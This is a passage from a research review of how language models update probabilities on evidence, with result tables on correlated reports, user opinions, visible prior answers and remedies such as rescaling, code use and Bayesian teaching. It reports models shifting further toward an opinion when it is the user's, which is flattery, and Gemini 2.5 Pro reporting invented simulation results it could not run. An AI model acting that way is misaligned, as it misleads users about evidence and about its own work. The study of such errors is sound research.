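A model can give each report the right weight and still over-update if it counts the same information several times. Shao and colleagues isolated this error by varying how much the three reports from one source, each right 65% of the time, depended on one another. Three agreeing reports are worth three if they are independent but only one if they are copies. The table shows how much weight Claude Haiku 5.5 gave to three agreeing reports before it received any special instruction. The first column is the correlation between the accuracy of one report and that of another:

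| Dependence between the reports | Correct weight (in reports) | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 | Update ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 over-updated slightly even on independent reports, and by more as the reports overlapped. When the reports were fully dependent, it gave three copies a weight of 2.9, almost as if they were three separate reports. From a prior of 50%, the copies should raise the credence to 65%, but that weight raises it to 86%. The weights are approximate because they come from a formula that fits this model only roughly.

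This experiment tests whether repetition causes over-updating, because the strength of each report never changed. The model seems to have made some use of the stated dependence at the two middle levels, where its weights fell, but to have nearly ignored it when the reports were identical.

On the same prompts, the other three models did not over-update as Haiku did. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct weights at the two middle levels. GPT-6 Luna under-updated, giving three agreeing reports a weight of only about 0.7 at one level and 0.8 at the other, which correspond to update ratios of roughly 0.4 and 0.6. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off. The four models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that reasoning caused the difference in accuracy.

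Repetition is probably a bigger problem outside such tests. A model that reads five news articles is usually not told how much they rely on the same press release, so it must work that out before it can correct for the overlap.

### Who holds the opinion

Chatbot users often mention their opinions. A user's opinion may be evidence, so a model that moves towards it is not necessarily flattering the user. Atwell and colleagues separate flattery from a response to evidence by attributing the same opinion to different people. They ask the model for a probability after giving it neutral evidence, again after adding that an unnamed person expects the outcome, and a third time with the user in place of that person. The tasks are predicting how conversations will end, judging whether actions are moral and judging whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country.

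Suppose a model gives an outcome a 67% probability based on the evidence alone, 72% if a stranger expects the outcome, and 80% if the user does. The stranger's opinion accounts for the first five points, which might be a reasonable response to evidence. The other eight points, or 1.9 decibans, arise only because the opinion is the user's. Atwell and colleagues found such extra shifts across several models, and the shifts usually made existing over-updates worse.

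The comparison with a stranger is a useful but imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues expect that mentioning only one outside opinion may hint at what the user believes. If so, the comparison already includes some flattery, and the measured effect is too small. But a user may know more about a case than an unnamed stranger, and then part of the extra shift is justified.

The experiment shows that the source of advice matters, but it doesn't explain why. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings teaches models to defer to advisers, which could explain why models respond too strongly to disagreement. They did not test this, and propose comparing models with and without this training. They also argue that deference can't be the whole explanation, because a deferential model would give too much weight to supporting advice as well as opposing advice. That argument depends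 on the low ratios for supporting advice, but measuring changes in percentage points may have kept those ratios low.

### When a model can see its own answer

The same models that gave opposing advice too much weight also kept their first answer more often when they could see it. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was displayed. With no advice, displaying the answer left the model's credence in it 21 percentage points too high. This is another spurious update, because the display only repeated what the model had already said.

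This can turn an over-update into an apparent under-update. The table shows how far the models' credence in their first answer was above or below the ideal observer's after opposing advice. A negative number means a model lost too much confidence in its answer.

| Model | First answer hidden (points) | First answer displayed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | −30.0 | +8.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −33.8 | +0.7 |
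| GPT-4o | −31.2 | −25.0 |

Gemma 3 12B moved much too far towards the adviser when its own answer was hidden, but not far enough on average when the answer was displayed. If researchers had tested only with the answer displayed, Gemma 3 12B would have seemed stubborn, and the larger Gemma would have seemed almost perfectly rational because its two errors happened to cancel. GPT-4o over-updated whether its answer was hidden or displayed. After subtracting the boost that comes from seeing the answer, Kumaran and colleagues still found that Gemma 3 12B gave opposing advice twice its proper weight, so both errors were present at once.

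Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the attachment to a visible answer:

- The model might simply copy what it sees. To check this, they asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was not copying blindly. The question was very easy, however, and a model that notices an obvious mistake might still copy an answer about which it is unsure.
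- Text in the prompt might outweigh knowledge stored in the network. They therefore invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the answer and the facts were both there to read. The attachment was about as strong as before, with changes in 17.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.
- The effect might depend on whose answer it is. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model, the attachment disappeared. The answering model changed that answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and in 31.3% when it was hidden.

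The third result is strange from a Bayesian point of view, because a model's own earlier answer comes from knowledge it still has, so seeing it again should change nothing. Another model's answer could contain new information, even if its accuracy is unknown. Yet Gemma became more confident after seeing its own answer, while seeing another model's answer made it no more likely to keep that answer.

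## Which remedies work for which failure?

If errors in the direction and size of an update are separate failures, some remedies should correct one but not the other. Rescaling is the clearest example, because it can only change how far a model's beliefs move. Extra reasoning, calculation outside the model and further training could in principle correct both, though some of them fix one error while causing another.

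### Rescaling the updates

Rescaling multiplies every shift that a model makes in log odds by the same positive number k:

corrected log odds = log prior odds + k × (reported log odds − log prior odds)

If a model's update ratio is always 2, a k of 0.5 corrects all its updates. Someone who doesn't know the ratio can estimate k from past questions with known outcomes, by choosing the value that gives the lowest log loss. Weaker evidence requires more outcomes. If a model starts from correct priors of 50% and moves 10 decibans on evidence worth 5, about 100 outcomes are enough to estimate k with a standard error of 0.1. If it moves 2 decibans on evidence worth 1, the same precision takes about 1,900 outcomes.

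Rescaling can't fix a model that updates sometimes in the right direction and sometimes in the wrong one. If a model's update ratio is −1 half the time and 3 otherwise, the best k is 0.2, which turns those ratios into −0.2 and 0.6. Half the updates still go the wrong way, and the other half go from too large to too small. The squared error in log odds falls from 4 times that of a model that never updates to 0.8 times, but most of that improvement comes from making the model respond much less to evidence. Wrong-direction updates need a different remedy, such as asking the model directly which way the evidence points.

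Even when a model always updates in the right direction, a single multiplier may not correct every update. Gemma 3 12B, for example, overweighted opposing advice by a larger factor when the adviser was 60% accurate than when the adviser was 70% accurate. A separate k for each strength of evidence would fix this, but to choose the right k, the user would have to know how strong the evidence is, and working that out is most of the model's task. Training with a proper scoring rule, as on EDB-Bio, also needs known outcomes, but it can change how the model weighs each result.

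### Reasoning and code

In Filbry and colleagues' ProteinWorld test, a model has all the information it needs and only has to calculate. The prompt gives the prior, some experimental results and the probability distributions that connect those results to invented classes of protein.

In a small example, four proteins each start at 25%. An experiment then gives a value that is 29 times as probable for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and almost impossible for the other two. The correct posteriors are 97% for Xylocorein and 3% for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 64% and 36%. It correctly ruled out the other two proteins, but it moved the odds of Xylocorein over Nebulase only to 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1, an update ratio of 0.17. Its credence in Nebulase also moved in the wrong direction, rising from 25% to 36% when it should have fallen to 3%. When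 the model could reason first, it gave the correct answer to three decimal places.

The full test had 40 runs, with eight classes of protein and up to six experiments in each. The five models that answered without reasoning were far from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. By the end, their credence in the true class was on average more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, three recent open models stayed close to the correct posterior regardless of the number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program. To stay that close, a model must get both the direction and the size of its updates nearly right.

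Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic slips, or answers that the models gave before finishing the calculation because they had run out of tokens. The models also spent thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers, which would use a lot of compute in a system that updates its beliefs at every step.

Reasoning was not enough in a harder version, where no formula gives the posterior and it has to be estimated by random simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers after two experiments in one example, where each protein again started at 25%.

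| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

With reasoning only, the model concluded that it needed a simulation, could not run one, and reported invented results. Its credence in Chronocortin fell when it should have risen, and its credence in Somatoplexin went to 85% on almost neutral evidence. Filbry and colleagues then told it not to simulate. It stopped inventing results and moved in the right direction for Chronocortin, but its direction for Glycorectin reversed, and it gave two proteins that were still possible a probability of 0%, which no later evidence could raise. The model had replaced whole distributions with their averages, so it overlooked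 the less typical cases in which those two proteins fit the results.

When the model could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein, and every answer was within two percentage points of the correct one. It also matched the Bayesian program over the full set of runs.

Code therefore improved both direction and size, so anyone who can use it this way has little need to diagnose the model's failure. But the ProteinWorld prompt states every likelihood, whereas with a newspaper article the model would have to estimate the likelihood ratio before a program could use it. If that estimate favors the wrong hypothesis, the program will move the belief in the wrong direction even if its arithmetic is correct.

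Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions and compared them with a reference built from each model's own likelihoods. Reasoning again made the models much more consistent, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. These results show only that the models were consistent with their own likelihoods.

### Calculating the update outside the model

A user can also take the update out of the model's hands. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, describe a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them with code, and looks for results that change a language model's beliefs. The system asks the model many times whether a hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the results. With GPT-4o it asks 30 times at each stage. If a of the n answers are "true" before the results and b of the n are "true" after them, the system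 calculates

prior = (1 + a) / (2 + n)

posterior = (1 + a + b) / (2 + 2n)

In a note added in February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues defend this calculation with a test on GPT-4o, which initially gave a credence of 0.96 to the claim that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After they showed it 25 facts that supported the claim and 25 that contradicted it, the model's own credence fell to 0.51, while the formula gave 0.74. They conclude that the model had ignored its prior and that an explicit calculation is necessary.

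If the facts really balance, their likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule the credence should have stayed at 0.96. The model's answer was too low by 13.6 decibans, and the formula's by 9.3. The formula removed about a third of the error, but its answer still implies that the facts are eight times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true.

The formula would make sense if the unknown were the share of studies that find a link between health and lifespan. An even split among 50 new studies should then pull the estimate towards one half, as 25 heads in 50 flips should for a coin of unknown bias. But no amount of balanced evidence should bring the probability of a yes-or-no claim closer to 50%.

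However, an equal number of facts on each side isn't necessarily balanced evidence. Suppose 90% of the facts we come across would support the claim if it were true, and 50% would if it were false. An even split would then be overwhelming evidence against the claim. Agarwal and colleagues don't report how strong the facts were, so 0.96 is the right answer only if we accept their description of the evidence as perfectly uncertain. The system's standard prompt also includes an instruction to judge the hypothesis from the available evidence. If the test used that wording, 0.51 may have been a reasonable answer to a question about the 50 facts alone.

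The formula is really a kind of rescaling. Its posterior lies about halfway between the prior and the model's answer after the evidence, as 0.74 lies about halfway between 0.96 and 0.51. It therefore roughly halves every shift in percentage points, whether or not the shift was right. In the bridge example, with a prior of 20% and a correct posterior of 43%, it would have these effects:

| Model's answer after the news | Posterior from the formula | Update ratio before | Update ratio after |
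|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 15% | −1 | −0.3 |
| 43% | 32% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 98% | 59% | 5 | 1.6 |

The extreme over-update becomes moderate, the reversal shrinks but still goes the wrong way, and the correct update becomes an under-update. The same note introduces an "evidence weight" that lets researchers choose how much the second set of answers counts. In the lifespan test, only a weight of zero would have kept the credence at 0.96, and at that weight the system would have ignored all evidence.

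A better approach would be to get likelihoods from the model and multiply the odds by them outside it. BED-LLM, an earlier system for Twenty Questions, comes close. It keeps a list of candidate animals, treats them as equally probable, and uses the model only to estimate how probable each answer would be for each animal. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt it with three recent reasoning models and compared it with a prompt that left the entire procedure to the model. With that prompt, the models identified the animal about as often as with BED-LLM. Guessing the animal is a loose test of whether a posterior is accurate, but the result suggests that a model that reasons well may gain little from outside calculation.

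### Imitating a Bayesian

Further training can change how a model updates. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to copy a program that follows Bayes' rule. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. After five rounds, a good assistant should have a fair idea of how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

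The program, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally probable and updates after each choice. Qiu and colleagues trained three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on conversations in which the program made the recommendations. For comparison, they trained other copies on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight that the user went on to choose. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

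| Correct recommendations | Original model | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, after one round | 37% | 50% | 57% |
| Flights, after five rounds | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The Bayesian Assistant itself scored 58% on flights after one round and 81% after five. Its guesses were often wrong, yet training on them worked better than training on the correct answers, and the same was true for the other two models on all three tasks. This is probably because nobody could work out the user's first choice from the evidence available at the time, so a model trained on that choice learns to give answers the evidence doesn't support, whereas the Assistant's guesses can always be worked out from the evidence.

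The original Gemma's accuracy was barely above the 33% expected by chance and was no higher after five rounds than after one, so it had either not updated or updated in no consistent direction. The taught model gained 19 points between the first round and the fifth, so on average its updates must have gone the right way, though accuracy doesn't show whether they were the right size.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the taught Gemma model put more probability on its favourite flight than the Bayesian Assistant did. To allow for this, they multiplied the Assistant's log odds between flights by four before comparing the two. When the taught model had recommended the wrong flight, this reduced the divergence from 0.42 to 0.38. For the model trained on correct answers, the same scaling increased it from 0.66 to 0.90.

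This decisiveness does not prove over-updating. The taught model learned to predict the program's recommendation, which is always the flight the program rates highest, and its training never showed how close the runner-up was. A perfect imitator would put nearly all its probability on the top-rated flight, even when the program rated two flights almost equally.

There is indirect evidence that the size of the updates also improved. Qiu and colleagues report that the taught Gemma responded to how much a choice revealed about the user, while the original did not. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the taught model tended to be less certain when the program was less certain, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the model trained on correct answers. When the taught model recommended the wrong flight, it still favored the program's second choice over its last, giving them average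 probabilities of 52% and 17%.

In a further test, 500 people replaced the simulated users. The original models did fairly well from the start but didn't improve over the rounds. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that the original models often rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption is a decent prior for real travellers, but the models failed to update it. The taught models improved with each round and beat the Bayesian Assistant, which did less well with people whose choices contradicted their stated preferences. All these tasks involve inferring preferences from choices, though, so none tests whether the skill carries over to a medical result or a news report.

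The quality of the teacher also matters more than how well the student copies it. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a study of a similar method, includes a comparison in which Llama 3.1 70B replaced the Bayesian teacher. Llama succeeded in 0.2% of episodes on a circuit puzzle and 7.8% on a film task, but its students had the lowest validation losses because its behaviour was the easiest to predict.

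### Knowing when to stay put

A remedy for under-updating could easily cause over-updating. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures the two errors separately with a benchmark called BeliefTrack. In one of its tasks, the model receives a list of possible rules and is then shown triples of numbers, one at a time, and told whether each fits a hidden rule. If 3, 8, 1 doesn't fit, then "the sum is greater than 10" is ruled out. After each triple, the model lists the rules that are still possible. The other task has the same format, with possible faults in an electrical circuit in place of rules and instrument readings in place of triples.

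The benchmark counts three kinds of failure. A "failed stay" is a wrong list after redundant evidence that leaves the correct list unchanged. A "failed update" is a wrong list after the host corrects an earlier result in a way that changes the correct list. A "failed isolation" is a wrong list after a distracting remark, such as a confident assertion that some other rule is correct, when the model answers correctly without the remark. Like the yes-or-no answers in DERELAB, these lists can't show which way or how far a credence moved.

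Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a prompt that told the model to keep track of valid evidence, recheck every hypothesis and ignore everything else. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded the model according to how far its list overlapped with the correct one. The table shows failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Task and failure | Original | With the prompt | Trained on rules | Trained on circuits |
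|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, failed stay | 47% | 49% | 6% | 31% |
| Rules, failed update | 60% | 69% | 8% | 34% |
| Rules, failed isolation | 84% | 81% | 19% | 42% |
| Circuits, failed stay | 43% | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Circuits, failed update | 63% | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| Circuits, failed isolation | 95% | 81% | 35% | 16% |

These rates overstate how often the model typically fails, because each case ran three times and counted as a failure if any run failed. If the runs were independent, a 47% rate would mean that about 19% of single runs failed.

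The prompt did little for this model. Its largest apparent benefit was on failed isolation in the circuit task, but that failure counts only when the model is right without the distraction, so a prompt that made the model wrong more often both with and without the distraction would also lower the rate. On the older Qwen2.5-7B, the prompt helped more with keeping an answer than with updating it. In the circuit task, failed stays fell from 99% to 48%, and failed updates only from 98% to 88%.

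Reinforcement learning reduced every kind of failure in both models, including on the task that the model had not trained on. Training therefore did more than make the models more willing to change their lists, which would have reduced failed updates but increased failed stays. It may have taught them something more general than when to revise, such as how to check each hypothesis against the evidence. A model that can't do this will produce wrong lists whether or not the lists should have changed.

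Partial credit seems to have helped. If two rules remain possible and the model lists those two and one more, it earns two thirds of the reward. After training on the rules task, Qwen3.5-9B had an average failure rate of 18% with partial credit, compared with 31% when Xu and colleagues rewarded only perfect lists.

They also tried to get the same improvement without retraining, by adding the average difference between the trained and untrained models' activations to the untrained model's activations. On cases that only the trained model got right, this cut failed updates by 92% in the rules task but by only 24% in the circuit task. The 92% figure is probably too high, because they chose the settings on the same cases they used to measure it.

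The fall in failed isolation is less clearly an improvement outside the benchmark. Training included no distracting remarks, yet the models became much better at ignoring them. In BeliefTrack, a user's "I am certain" about a rule is designed to carry no evidence, so ignoring it is always correct, but a real user may know something the model doesn't. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that filters out too much could respond less to legitimate feedback, and their tests include no case where the user's remark deserved some weight.
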